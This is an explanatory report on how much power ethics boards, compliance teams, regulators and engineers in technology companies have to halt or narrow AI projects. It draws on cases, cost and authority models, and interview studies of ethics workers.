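# Ethics boards and compliance teams in technology companies: which can stop an AI project

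## What it means to stop an AI project, and who in a company can do it

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) appoint people who can object to a project. Some sit on ethics boards, some work in responsible-AI teams, some are lawyers or privacy officers, and at the developers of the most capable models some run tests that a model must pass before release. The effect of an objection varies widely. In 2022 the AI ethics board of Axon, the maker of the Taser stun gun, voted 8–4 against a small pilot of Taser-carrying drones, and within weeks the company announced a much bigger drone plan, as nine members recounted in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). A year later Google postponed the European launch of its chatbot Bard after Ireland's privacy regulator sent it a list of questions, according to The Irish Times' *Google launches Bard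 chatbot in Europe* (2023). Whether an objection can stop a project matters most when the company's leaders want to go ahead.

### What counts as a halt

A halt is a decision that keeps an AI project from going ahead as planned. The simplest form is refusal. In 2020 Google Cloud turned away a financial firm that wanted AI to help it choose borrowers, the company told Reuters for *Voice mimicry and mind control*. A halt can also be a delay, as with Bard, which reached Europe in July 2023 with clearer notices and more controls for users. A company can also narrow a release to fewer uses or fewer customers. Microsoft did this with its face recognition service when it required new customers to apply for access, a change it announced in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*.

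A company can also withdraw something it already sells. In June 2022 Microsoft said it would remove tools that guess a person's age, gender and emotional state from a picture of the face (Hill, 2022, *Microsoft Plans to Eliminate Face Analysis Tools in Push for 'Responsible A.I.'*). The fifth form is a stop to training, which takes effect before there is a product to withhold. European privacy authorities forced the social network X to stop training its chatbot Grok on European users' data (Meyer, 2024, *Yet another Big Tech company faces a regulatory crackdown over AI privacy*). X agreed only after the Irish regulator took it to court (ABC News, *Google's AI model faces European Union scrutiny from privacy watchdog*).

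A count of refusals is a misleading measure of a reviewer's effect, though an easy one to make. A Microsoft panel spent more than two years debating software that reproduces a voice from a short sample, then approved its full release on conditions, including a check that the speaker had consented. That review would add nothing to a count of refusals. Reviewers can also stop projects without leaving any record, because a product team that knows what they turn down can drop or redesign an idea before filling in a form.

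Counting stopped projects can also make a reviewer seem more powerful than it is, because turning away one customer costs a company much less than shelving a flagship product. A vote against a project may not stop it, either. Axon's ethics board voted against its Taser drone, but the company paused the project only after nine board members resigned, according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*.

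### From idea to launch

A hypothetical software product infers job applicants' emotions from their faces in recorded interviews. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes a process that such a product might go through. The product team answers a few factual questions, and an internal tool uses the answers to sort the project by risk and list the requirements it must meet.

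The people who help the team with those requirements belong to, or work closely with, an ethics team, whose daily work is to find and reduce ethical harms in products. Microsoft has a central ethics team, the Office of Responsible AI, and a network of "champions" inside the product groups. These people tend to see a project early, when it is still easy to change.

A compliance team is the legal, privacy and risk staff who check that a project meets laws, regulators' orders and binding standards. It should be involved just as early. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, a company must assess the risks of some kinds of data processing before it starts, which for an AI model can mean before training. In September 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2024) opened an inquiry into whether Google was required to make such an assessment, and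 whether it had done so, before using Europeans' personal data to develop a model called PaLM 2. The regulator may also learn of a product at this stage, since its staff regularly talk with companies before a launch, according to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC Annual Report* (2025).

An ethics board is a committee of outsiders or staff that judges projects by ethical principles rather than legal rules. It normally sees a project only when someone refers it. Microsoft's nearest equivalent is its Sensitive Uses review, which covers projects whose foreseeable use or misuse could seriously affect a person's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. The interview software would meet the first criterion. Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft carried out more than 450 of these reviews, and nearly 2,500 reviews of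 generative AI products and features. The programme also helps the company spot systems that the law may class as high-risk, so ethics and compliance work overlap in practice.

A board of outsiders sees much less of a company's work. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) notes that Axon's board held two official meetings a year, with contact in between as needed.

Highly capable models must pass a further check, the release gate, before the developer releases them or trains them further. The rules are in the developer's safety framework, a published document that sets out which dangerous capabilities call for which safeguards, and who decides. In its answers to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate. This gate would probably not stop the interview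 software, because Microsoft's framework covers threats to national security and large-scale public safety, not unfairness to job applicants.

The board of directors sits above all of these and, despite its name, has little in common with an ethics board. Directors can replace senior executives. At Microsoft, the board's environmental, social and public policy committee regularly hears from the company's responsible-AI leaders, and a council of executives led by the president and the chief technology officer meets quarterly. Bodies that meet this infrequently can set policy and settle a few hard cases, but they can hardly examine thousands of releases a year, so the people with the most power over a launch are the least likely to look at it closely.

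The executive who runs a product usually approves its launch, though the chief executive usually approves very large ones. Whoever approves the launch is also responsible for revenue and the launch date. A reviewer's power depends largely on whether that executive can approve the launch without the reviewer's consent.

### How the reviewers came about

Ethics boards came before safety frameworks and laws on the most capable AI models. *What is an AI ethics board?* (2018), by the law firm CMS, reports that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, set up a board whose members it would not name, and that the public board of DeepMind's health division first met in June 2016. Microsoft founded an ethics committee in 2017, and Google and IBM followed in 2018. The GDPR began to apply in 2018 and gave privacy staff a law to cite. That year, CMS asked whether a company needed a separate ethics board or could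 rely on its compliance office, and warned that an approval step would lengthen the time to market. Safety frameworks date from 2023, when Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs. Laws aimed at the most capable models followed in 2025. The European Union's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August, and California enacted its own statute in September.

### Advice and binding refusal

A reviewer is advisory if the company may lawfully and openly ignore its refusal. Axon's board was advisory, and its members knew this when they joined. Advice can still influence a company. The members credited themselves with keeping facial recognition out of Axon's products and with the withdrawal of a tool that gathered data from social media. But an advisory board cannot stop the company once its leaders have made up their minds.

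An override is a decision to go ahead with a project despite a reviewer's objection. A refusal is binding if the project's owners cannot override it on their own authority, though someone more senior may be able to. The same refusal can therefore bind some people in a company but not others. When Google Cloud's ethics committee voted against the lending project, the sales staff had to turn the client away, but no law would have prevented Google's top management from reversing the decision.

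Schuett and colleagues doubt that a board inside a company can ever legally bind the company. An outside board can do so by contract, but the worst legal consequence of disobeying it is liability for breach. The contract might let the company's directors override the board, for instance by a majority as large as the board's. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues knew of only one ethics board with binding powers, Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on content on Facebook and Instagram, not on whether Meta may launch a product. They attribute this rarity to companies not wanting to give the power away.

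An advisory board can also put pressure on a company by publishing its objection, or its members can resign. Employees may threaten to leave, and shareholders may protest. Axon's pause suggests that such pressure sometimes works. But board members can resign only once, and doing so leaves the company with fewer internal critics.

Nobody in the company has the authority to override a regulator's order. The company can challenge the order in court, change the product or leave the market.

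### A legal rule and an ethical criterion

Whether a refusal is binding is a separate question from whether it rests on a legal or an ethical standard. The interview software illustrates how the two standards differ.

A compliance officer in Europe would turn to Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act, which prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The officer would check whether the company is selling the system, putting it into service or using it, whether the system infers emotions from biometric data such as facial images, whether the setting is a workplace or school, and whether the exception applies. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the ban covers recruitment, even though job applicants are not yet employees. The officer does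 not have to weigh the product's benefits against its harms, because the legislators have already done so.

An ethics board would reason more like Google's company-wide review council, which held back new emotion-reading services partly because people in different cultures connect facial cues with different feelings. With the interview software, an applicant could miss out on a job because the system misread her face. This is a good reason for concern, but the product team can offer better training data, a human check on every score or a trial in one country, and reasonable board members may disagree about whether that is enough.

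The ethical criterion covers more cases than the ban, because the worry about misreading people also applies to uses that the ban allows. The ban allows a call centre to track its customers' anger. It also does not cover software that infers emotion from written text, such as a tool that judges applicants by the tone of their cover letters, or a version of the interview software that companies sell and use only outside the European Union.

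The legal rule is also less clear than the checklist suggests. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* finds it unclear whether the ban covers a meeting transcription tool that can infer emotions as a side function. The line between emotion and mood is equally uncertain. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, as Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices*, so a compliance officer also exercises judgment in borderline cases.

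The two standards can rest on the same reason. The preamble to the AI Act gives cultural variation in how people express emotion as one reason for the ban. The Google council had made the same point some years earlier, but the Act added a legal duty and a penalty.

Legal objections are often binding and ethical ones only advisory, but the Google Cloud committee judged by ethical principles and its refusal held. An executive may also decide to take the risk after a company lawyer warns that a product probably breaks the law.

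### Five questions to ask of any reviewer

A group's title is a poor guide to its power, since a "council" may only hold meetings while an office with a dull name may delay a launch for months. The answers to five questions show how much power a group has.

1. Must the project come to the reviewer? A board cannot stop what it never sees. Axon had undertaken to consult its board, yet it announced drones for schools, a use that the board had never evaluated, according to the Policing Project's *ION Takeaways*.

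2. Does a refusal bind? The test is whether the project's owners can carry on regardless, whatever the reviewer's charter calls its decisions.

3. Who can override it? A refusal that the head of the product can reverse is worth little against that person's own project. One that only the chief executive or the directors can reverse will stop most projects, though perhaps not the ones that the chief executive cares about most.

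4. Who can dissolve the reviewer? Senior managers can disband an internal board when they choose, and its members know this when they vote. They cannot disband a regulator.

5. What does the company lose by ignoring it? For breaches of Article 5 the AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of annual worldwide turnover, as Pingen (2025) sets out, and for a large company the higher figure is the limit. With a turnover of €100 billion, that is €7 billion. In the United States a regulator may hold a company to a consent order, a settlement that places enforceable duties on that one company, often for many years. A company that ignores its ethics board risks bad press and the loss of some staff. That can hurt, but executives can rarely tell in advance how much, and they may reasonably bet that it will pass.

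## Why a legal rule might stop a project that an ethical objection cannot: the theory

A fine and a week of bad press are both costs, so a simple model can put them on the same scale. Suppose that a company gains G by launching a product now. A reviewer objects. If the company ignores the objection, it will pay a penalty F with probability p, and it will lose R through damage to its reputation and the departure of staff. A company that cares only about money gives way when

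p × F + R > G.

If no law backs the objection, only R remains on the left-hand side.

### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. A launch is worth $50 million to a company. Its ethics board objects, but managers expect the resulting bad press and resignations to cost only $5 million, so they launch. Suppose the product also breaks a rule that carries a $1 billion penalty. If the managers put the chance of enforcement at 2%, the expected penalty is $20 million. This brings the total expected cost to $25 million, so they still launch. At 10%, the expected penalty is $100 million, and they cancel the launch. The break-even chance of enforcement is 4.5%.

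The rule and the penalty are the same at 2% as at 10%, so a law constrains a company like this one only where enforcement is credible.

Lawmakers can try to make up for weak enforcement with bigger penalties. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in the New York University Law Review, set a company's liability at the harm done divided by the probability of detection. If a product does $100 million of harm and regulators catch one such case in ten, the penalty should be $1 billion. Caps on fines limit this remedy. The EU's AI Act, for example, caps fines at 7% of turnover, however few offenders regulators catch.

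A reviewer can also win by asking for less, because this lowers G, the amount the company loses by giving way. A three-week delay might cost only $3 million, so an ethical objection with R at $5 million would be enough to obtain the delay. An ethical objection could even stop the whole launch if it caused the company to lose engineers it could not replace.

The model treats a company as one person, but the head of a product may collect a bonus this year while the company pays the fine four years later. Eckstein and Shapira, in *Compliance Gatekeepers* (2024), note that managers whose pay depends on the current share price may not want anyone to stop them from making short-term profits by skirting the rules. Personal liability brings individuals' incentives closer to the company's. American criminal law can hold a "responsible corporate officer" to account, and shareholders can sue directors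 who fail to oversee compliance. However, shareholders do not always want compliance. Eckstein and Shapira cite a case study of pollution by the chemical company DuPont that describes conditions under which cheating is profitable even for long-term shareholders.

The model applies to leaders who want to go ahead with a project and will do so if they expect to gain more than they lose. It doesn't cover the executives who obey the law however unlikely they are to be punished, or those who take ethical advice even at a loss.

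### Formal and real authority

Executives can weigh costs only if they know about them, and they often depend on other people for that knowledge. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In its model, a principal has the right to decide and an agent proposes a project. Both try to find out what the possible projects are worth. The principal succeeds with probability E and the agent with probability e. If the principal succeeds, she chooses the project she prefers. Otherwise she accepts the agent's proposal, because she expects to gain something from it and might do worse by guessing.

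Her expected gain is

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B,

minus the cost of her own research. B is the value to her of her favourite project. The number α, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how well the agent's favourite serves her too. The more she trusts the agent's aims, the less reason she has to check his work.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that an executive can study one launch in ten and that the product team understands its proposal in eight cases in ten. She decides 10% of cases herself. The team's proposal goes through unexamined in 72% (0.9 × 0.8), and in the remaining 18% neither side knows enough and nothing happens. The team therefore controls about seven times as many cases as she does, even though she has the right to decide them all.

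A reviewer inside a company may be either the agent or the principal. A privacy lawyer who can only advise is an agent. She can still decide a case in practice if the executive does not know the law and believes she wants the company to succeed. It helps that she can show him a statute or a regulator's letter. Aghion and Tirole call this hard information, meaning the other party can verify it at once. An ethics reviewer who thinks a product will humiliate people often has only soft information, which amounts to a suggestion. The executive may think his own judgment on the matter is as good as hers.

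A committee that must approve each launch is in the principal's position, and it can lose real authority by having too much to do or too little time. Aghion and Tirole show that a principal investigates less when a product will soon be obsolete, because each week of checking uses up a larger share of its useful life. A principal who can step in only after work has begun will stop it only if the loss from continuing is greater than the cost of stopping. A committee that first sees a model after months of training should therefore refuse less often than one that sees the plan.

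Aghion and Tirole point out that if some projects would seriously harm the principal, she can withhold approval until the agent produces evidence that rules those projects out. This gives a committee that cannot assess a model itself one good option, which is to require the developers to prove that the model lacks a dangerous capability before it approves the project.

A right to refuse can also leave a reviewer less informed. In the model, an agent tells the principal less when their aims differ sharply, because she might use what she learns to overrule him. Engineers may therefore speak more freely to an adviser than to someone who can end their project.

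Aghion and Tirole also describe superiors who build a reputation for stepping in only on important matters. Such an executive might accept an ethics team's advice on small projects for years, then override it on the first project she cares about. A long record of accepted advice is therefore weak evidence that the team has power.

### Gatekeepers

Some reviewers control something the company needs. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) studies liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it. The auditor is the standard example, since a listed American company needs an accountant's signature on its annual accounts. *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?* (Partnoy, 2001) summarizes Kraakman's "gate" as the certification without which the wrongdoing cannot proceed.

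A gatekeeper has to be willing to turn away a paying client. Partnoy doubts the common argument that auditors and investment banks will do so to protect their reputations. He argues that a rational gatekeeper compares the short-term gain from a false certificate with the long-term loss of reputation, and the gain may be larger. Legal liability makes a false certificate more expensive. The calculation is the same as in the cost model, except that the reviewer now makes it.

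Employees can be gatekeepers as well. *From the Regulatory Abyss* (2016) examines the Uniform Securities Act, a model for American state laws, under which in-house lawyers and accountants may be liable for violations when their outside counterparts are not. By analogy, a privacy officer at an AI company has a gatekeeper's power if the law requires her signature before a launch and holds her personally responsible if what she signs is false, and if the company cannot get the signature from someone more willing. An ethics reviewer rarely has any of these advantages. A company may put a box for the ethics team on its launch form, but the managers who designed the form can remove the box.

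Tuch (2017) sets out the weaknesses of this approach in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*. Gatekeepers depend financially on the clients they monitor, and they may care more about escaping liability than about preventing wrongdoing. When several gatekeepers work on one transaction, they can miss problems that fall outside each one's role. Financial dependence is probably a worse problem inside a firm, because an employee depends on one company for her whole salary. To escape liability, she may also refuse too readily or avoid learning awkward facts.

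Tuch assesses a remedy that Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels modelled on anti-money-laundering rules. Gatekeepers would have to report suspected wrongdoing to a regulator and would receive immunity if they acted in good faith. A similar duty for compliance staff would raise p without requiring them to block a launch themselves. Tuch supports the proposal but sees a problem with the immunity. Broad immunity gives a gatekeeper who has filed a report less reason to keep checking, while with narrow immunity the duty to report may only add to the gatekeeper's costs.

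### Vague principles and "ethics washing"

Even a reviewer with the power to refuse a project needs a standard to apply, and critics say that ethical principles are too vague to serve as one. Google's AI principles, for example, included the instruction to "be socially beneficial". A product team can almost always point to people its product helps, and the reviewer can point to people it harms, but the principle includes no method for weighing one group against the other. The decision then falls to whoever has formal authority, usually an executive who wants to launch the product.

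"Ethics washing" is the use of ethical language to look responsible and prevent regulation without changing what the company does. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, argues that companies and governments often treat ethics as an easy alternative to legislation. He also describes "ethics shopping", in which a company picks the principles that restrict it least. In one of his examples, repeated in DataEthics' *Ethics washing is when ethics is a substitute for regulation*, a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team stressed at a 2018 conference how ethically the company behaved. She blamed the British government for the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis.

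Parviainen, in *Big Tech's Capitalization of AI Ethics* (2024), extends the charge to universities. She argues that technology companies improve their reputations by funding academic ethicists, while ethics committees and philosophers inside the companies have little power over policy. Her examples, which include Facebook's gift of $7.5 million to the Technical University of Munich for an AI ethics centre, show that companies pay for ethics research, but not that an ethics committee can never stop a product.

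Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, agrees that companies put on a shallow appearance of ethical behaviour. But she also warns against "ethics bashing", which reduces moral philosophy to things like ethics boards and self-regulation schemes and then dismisses it along with them. A board's lack of power is a good reason to distrust the board, but no reason to think its moral argument was wrong, and legislators need such arguments when they decide what to prohibit.

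Vagueness is part of the problem, but an ethical principle is weak mainly when the company it restrains has the final say on what it means. The legal duty to take reasonable care is about as vague as most ethical principles, yet companies pay damages for breaching it because a court decides what it means. Schuett and colleagues suggest that an ethics board could interpret a company's principles case by case, and they expect this to work better if the interpretations are binding and the principles are public.

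### Compliance on paper

Relying on compliance is also risky, because a team that judges only by legal rules must approve a harmful product if it is lawful, and legislators cannot foresee every harmful product.

Companies can also influence what counts as obeying the law. The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed this argument from the history of civil rights law, most fully in her book *Working Law* (2016). American statutes prohibited discrimination at work but left unclear what employers had to do. Employers responded with anti-discrimination policies, grievance procedures and equal-opportunity offices, which personnel managers and lawyers spread from company to company. Over time, judges came to accept these structures as evidence that an employer treated people fairly, often without asking whether the structures worked. Edelman called the result symbolic compliance. The legal scholar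 Ari Waldman has since applied her theory to privacy work in technology companies.

In the invented example, the company did not launch its product when the chance of a $1 billion penalty was 10%. Suppose it now spends $2 million on risk assessments, training and a new office, and regulators see this record and investigate other companies instead. If the chance of a penalty falls to 2%, the expected penalty drops from $100 million to $20 million. The compliance team's work has then helped the company launch the same product.

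Eckstein and Shapira describe a similar pattern among the law firms, accountants and consultants who advise companies on compliance. Managers can say that they relied on reputable experts, and the experts can say that they relied on what the managers told them. Prosecutors and courts often give companies credit for hiring such advisers, which makes the arrangement more attractive. Eckstein and Shapira would make that credit depend on whether the advisers face liability or at least disclosure. They also cite research suggesting that heavy spending on compliance has not curbed corporate wrongdoing. Their argument mainly concerns outside firms that want repeat business. Compliance employees have no new services to sell, but they answer to the same managers.

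Symbolic compliance is harder when a rule is specific and someone outside the company checks the product itself. The employers Edelman studied had room to define compliance because the statutes were unclear and judges looked at procedures. A company has less room to define compliance when a regulator tests its chatbot before release.

### How design changes an ethics board's power

A company could give an ethics board some of the advantages of law. Schuett and colleagues discuss the choices it would face, beginning with the board's legal form. Penalties in an outside board's contract would add the cost model's F to an ethical objection, though the board would still judge by ethical principles. Suppose the company must pay $60 million if it launches against the board's refusal, and the board is 90% likely to enforce the clause. The expected penalty is $54 million. Adding $5 million for lost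 reputation and resignations brings the expected cost to $59 million, which is enough to stop the $50 million launch.

The threat works only if the board is willing to collect the penalty from the company that funds it, so the funding arrangement affects whether a binding refusal is credible. Schuett and colleagues recommend funding the board indirectly and give Meta's Oversight Board as an example. Meta paid several years' money in advance into a trust, which funded a separate company that engaged the board's members. The annual budget was $20 million. Axon paid the members of its former ethics board $5,000 a year and another $5,000 for each meeting they attended. Small fees may leave members freer to resign, but they do not pay for much of the members' time.

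A company that appoints each new board member can gradually weaken the board by replacing critics with friends. Schuett and colleagues prefer a board that chooses its own new members, and they would not let anyone remove a member because of a decision on a case. An employee on an internal board has less protection, since she may suffer for opposing a launch even if she keeps her seat.

Internal boards have better access to information. Their members know whom to ask and can hear about a project early, whereas an outside board relies largely on what the company chooses to share. Managers can withhold a test result, send it late or bury it in a long document. Schuett and colleagues advise boards to cross-check what managers tell them, for instance with internal auditors or a few trusted employees. This partly solves the problem of the uninformed principal. An outside board that has a contract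 but no access to staff has formal authority but little real authority.

Voting rules can matter as much. Schuett and colleagues warn that a board that needs a large majority or a high quorum may be unable to act. A deadlocked board stops a launch that needs its approval, but not one that goes ahead unless the board objects. Long notice periods can also keep a board from acting in time. The Oversight Board's rules required eight weeks' notice for a meeting in person, though only two days for a remote one. A board that could meet only on eight weeks' notice would meet too late for many AI launches.

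### Three predictions

If this theory is right, reviewers who have only ethical arguments should win mainly when the company would lose little by agreeing, for example by losing a small customer, accepting a short delay or dropping a minor feature. They should lose more often as the value of the project rises, unless many employees or outsiders support them. If a company repeatedly shelved major products on its ethics team's advice, with no legal threat and no prospect of resignations, that would be evidence against the theory.

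If the cost model is right, legal rules should stop projects mainly where companies expect enforcement. Companies should halt projects most often after a regulator has contacted them, taken them to court or punished a competitor. Where the regulator is weak, the same rule should lead companies to complete paperwork but stop few projects. If companies often stopped projects under laws that nobody enforces, that would suggest they obey for reasons the model leaves out.

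If the theory is right, a reviewer's position in the company matters more than the kind of standard she applies. An ethics committee should therefore stop more projects than a compliance team that can only advise, as long as launches need the committee's consent and product heads cannot override or dissolve it. If advisory compliance teams regularly stop projects that such committees approve, legal standards have more effect on their own than the theory implies.

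## What people who do ethics work in companies say: interviews and surveys

If the cost model is right, a reviewer who has only ethical arguments should win mainly when the company loses little by giving way. People who do this work can say whether that matches their experience. Seven research teams published interviews with about 170 people between 2019 and 2024. About half of the interviewees worked on AI ethics, and most of the rest were engineers and other technical workers. Interviews like these help explain how a company sets an objection aside, but they can't reliably show how often it does so.

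### Reviews that a product team can skip

Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, interviewed 17 people at well-known companies with more than 1,000 employees and a large presence in California. Fifteen led teams or had ethics in their job description, and the other two were outspoken employees with no staff. The researchers call such people "ethics owners", because in corporate speech owning something means being responsible for it. These ethics owners had little power. A senior leader in a research division said that an ethics review has to offer the product team something it values, and that if the review is only an obstacle, "people literally won't do it, because they don't have to".

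Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, heard much the same at companies with between 6,000 and several hundred thousand employees. They spent about 40 hours at industry talks, conferences and webinars in 2022 and interviewed 25 people, 21 of whom had worked on responsible AI. The other four were machine-learning staff who could describe how colleagues saw ethics workers. Most of the ethics workers could neither require a review early in development nor order changes before a launch. Product teams were usually friendly, but they often asked for advice after they had trained the model and had a launch date to meet. One informant with a background in philosophy wondered why a team had "ended up going to ethics review so late in the game". Stanford HAI's *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023) reports that in some cases the ethics team asked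 for a delay to fix a problem and the manager in charge declined.

One of the four machine-learning staff, whom the researchers call Siva, was a director at a large company. He had never consulted his company's fairness team and bristled at the suggestion. He said that launches already had their own reviews and metrics, and that ethical problems rarely came up because the company was well managed. Academics had publicly criticised the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. Ali and colleagues also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible-AI team at their own company. This is a very small sample, but the other five were clearly not waiting for such a team's approval.

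Some companies had been doing AI ethics work for years by 2023, but people doing it still had trouble getting access to products and information about them. For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people in the United States between February and July 2023. They were mainly engineers, product managers and researchers who had worked on AI ethics within the previous three years, at eight companies. Half worked in social media and half at firms that sell software to other businesses. One interviewee described a team that had engineers, designers and product managers but no product, so its members had to "go out and find the products to work with". Another said that product teams sometimes kept their release dates secret. A third interviewee could not get access to a version of the product that behaved like the one customers would use, and had to write scripts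 to collect the product's outputs from outside.

### Persuasion in place of authority

Ethics staff who cannot require changes have to rely on goodwill. Ali and colleagues call them "ethics entrepreneurs" because they have to win support for their work one team at a time. One, whom the researchers call Dave, would find out who had the most influence on a product team and who needed to be in the room when he presented his results. Another said she had to keep messaging engineers for help, but not so often that she annoyed them. Ethics workers can easily lose this influence because companies reorganise often, which forces them to start again with new people; one intern had three bosses in three months.

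The ethics teams that Ahlawat and colleagues studied also had to earn goodwill. They ran workshops, built tools that engineers would find easy to use, and fixed small problems in minor products, partly to show that they were worth working with. Several informants also compromised on timing, letting a product team spread its fixes over a number of releases rather than insisting on all of them before the first.

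Many avoid moral language. One informant told Ali and colleagues that she very rarely says "fairness" or "ethics" to a product team, because the words put people on guard. Instead, she offers to help them make a better product. This can be sincere, since some of the people in *Minimum Viable Ethics* saw a model that insults its users or invents facts as simply a bad product, and thought customers would agree.

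Ethics staff can also use a company's fear of bad press to influence projects. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019, when the work was less established. Fourteen of the 26 worked on responsible AI alone, and 11 did it on top of their official jobs. They most often described organisations that acted only under outside pressure, especially from the media. Some asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, found out about a system. Others argued that it was much cheaper to fix a problem before launch than after it.

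Ethics staff were most effective when they could invoke the law. They told Ahlawat and colleagues that they took guidance from legal and policy staff and chose their priorities partly by regulatory risk. They also reminded product teams of expensive lawsuits. One informant advised letting the legal department settle disputes, because a single lawyer who says that a regulation requires something "will override any amount of executive disgruntlement and disagreement". Some companies had set up whole teams to document their models for a particular law or to make ad delivery less unfair.

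A statute is hard information in Aghion and Tirole's sense, and an ethics worker who cites a statute can also name who will object and roughly what the objection will cost the company. The company can much more easily put off a warning that a product may harm people in a way nobody has yet seen.

The law also settles questions that ethics staff cannot. Engineers trying out fairness tools asked one of Ali and colleagues' informants what score they had to reach, 80% or 85%, and often there was no agreed figure. The study's informants agreed that regulation would make leaders take the work seriously, especially if it came with financial penalties, but some feared crude rules, such as one forcing every platform to collect demographic data about its users.

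A crisis can give ethics teams power for a few weeks that a law would give them permanently. Ahlawat and colleagues report that ethics teams had more freedom to change models during elections, public unrest or a scandal. One engineer's emergency measure for handling sensitive content grew into a longer project. But a team that gains power only in a crisis cannot use it to stop a launch before the launch causes one.

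### What gets through and what does not

The title *Minimum Viable Ethics* plays on "minimum viable product", the most basic version of a product that a company will release. The ethics work that survives is mostly work that a regulator, a large group of customers or a journalist would notice was missing. A manager who worked on fairness said that if there was no legal risk in the near or medium term, and fairness seriously harmed the product, there was "virtually no way to get that work on the road today".

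Companies accept measurement more readily than anything else ethics teams propose. Ethics teams added fairness scores to the software that companies use to compare two versions of a product on real users, and they persuaded engineers to document their models. These changes take little effort from product teams and don't alter their plans. An informant whose team had built such a score into its company's testing system said that getting people to act on it was a separate problem. Many informants did not know how product teams reached their final decisions. Ali and colleagues cite a survey by Sasha Costanza-Chock and others in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that were not carried out. That figure counts anyone who had even one recommendation ignored in their career, so it does not show how often this happens.

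Ethics teams sometimes limited a product, which is a modest form of stopping it. *Minimum Viable Ethics*, by Ahlawat and colleagues, describes an ethics team that wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs in a generative AI product because people might misuse them. The product team saw this functionality as an exciting selling point. After some argument, it kept the feature and chose instead to accept more cautious settings elsewhere in the system. None of the paper's informants gave an example of an ethics team cancelling a launch.

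Companies also adopt quick fixes, even bad ones. One company introduced a list of blocked words shortly before publicly demonstrating its most important products, and the list broke other systems. Blocking words that describe people's identities can protect a company from an embarrassing output while making those people invisible in the product.

Concerns about small groups tend to fail because leaders judge an ethics project by how many users it affects. When one engineer wanted to promote better local content for civic life, the product team resisted because so little content would not advance its main goals. Work on explaining a model's decisions or giving users more control also lost priority as teams turned to legal compliance. One informant complained that her colleagues were now doing the right thing for the business and for compliance, but not for the people who would use the products.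 Relying on the law therefore gets ethics staff a hearing on the subjects it covers but leaves them less time for everything else.

Companies are least likely to act on harms that nobody can yet prove. An intern told Ali and colleagues that his team had to find evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restraining it. He never saw evidence that strong. Because the objector has to prove the case, uncertainty makes a launch more likely. Even known faults may go unfixed. Staff at different companies told Ahlawat and colleagues that they had known before release about some of the generative AI failures that later made the news, but that fixing them had not been a priority.

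Several ethics workers thought that their job was to supply information and that product managers should make the decisions. One was annoyed that product teams cut corners on ethics to move faster, but thought those teams should have the last word because a model must also be useful and affordable. Another agreed with a decision to release a new technology as an experiment, with a warning that it would make mistakes. Ethics team members probably supported some of the launches that look like defeats for them.

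### Engineers who object

Engineers have a source of power that ethics staff usually lack, because the product may not get built without them. Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system and what they did about them. They received 115 survey responses between May and August 2022 and interviewed 21 of the respondents. Many worked for contractors, non-profits or companies outside the technology industry, and not all of the systems involved AI.

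An engineer's chance of getting a concern addressed depended largely on how much of the business they were questioning. One engineer reported a possible error in simulations of construction cranes. Several well-known crane accidents had made everybody nervous, and the company investigated at once and found a data-entry mistake. At the other extreme, an engineer at a payday lender objected to its whole business model. He saw no point in raising this, because he would have been asking the founders to close the company.

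One engineer's manager wanted a workplace app to track employees' locations at all times, although most of them had installed it on their own phones. The engineer proposed turning tracking off when people left the site. His manager shared his concern about privacy but rejected the change because it was too much work. The engineer resigned and later heard that the client had cancelled the project. He thought a resignation could make a client doubt that the contractor could manage the job.

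A machine-learning researcher had more success without a confrontation. He worried that a system for identifying people by their faces would be used for surveillance. He told his managers that the team was too small for such a difficult project, and they agreed to build a system that only checks whether two pictures show the same person. In a third case, an engineer refused to work on a rushed update to hospital software and told his manager to write him up or fire him. The managers then reconsidered whether they needed the update.

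Individual engineers do sometimes stop or narrow a project, and a few of these cases go further than anything in the interviews with ethics teams. But an engineer's refusal does not reliably stop a project. Another respondent turned down a contract, and the company hired someone else. The respondent then wondered whether it would have been better to take the work and do it badly. Refusing is also easier for people with savings, so whether a project stops can depend on the finances of the person working on it. Engineers with families to support said they felt less free to object, and one pointed out that Indian workers on American H-1B visas may have to leave the country if they cannot quickly find another job.

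*The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023), based on interviews with 40 developers, reports somewhat more hopeful findings. Developers had some authority to intervene in their systems for ethical reasons, and often did not realise how many ethical decisions they were making. This is compatible with what Widder and colleagues found if developers control many details of a system while their managers decide whether it should exist.

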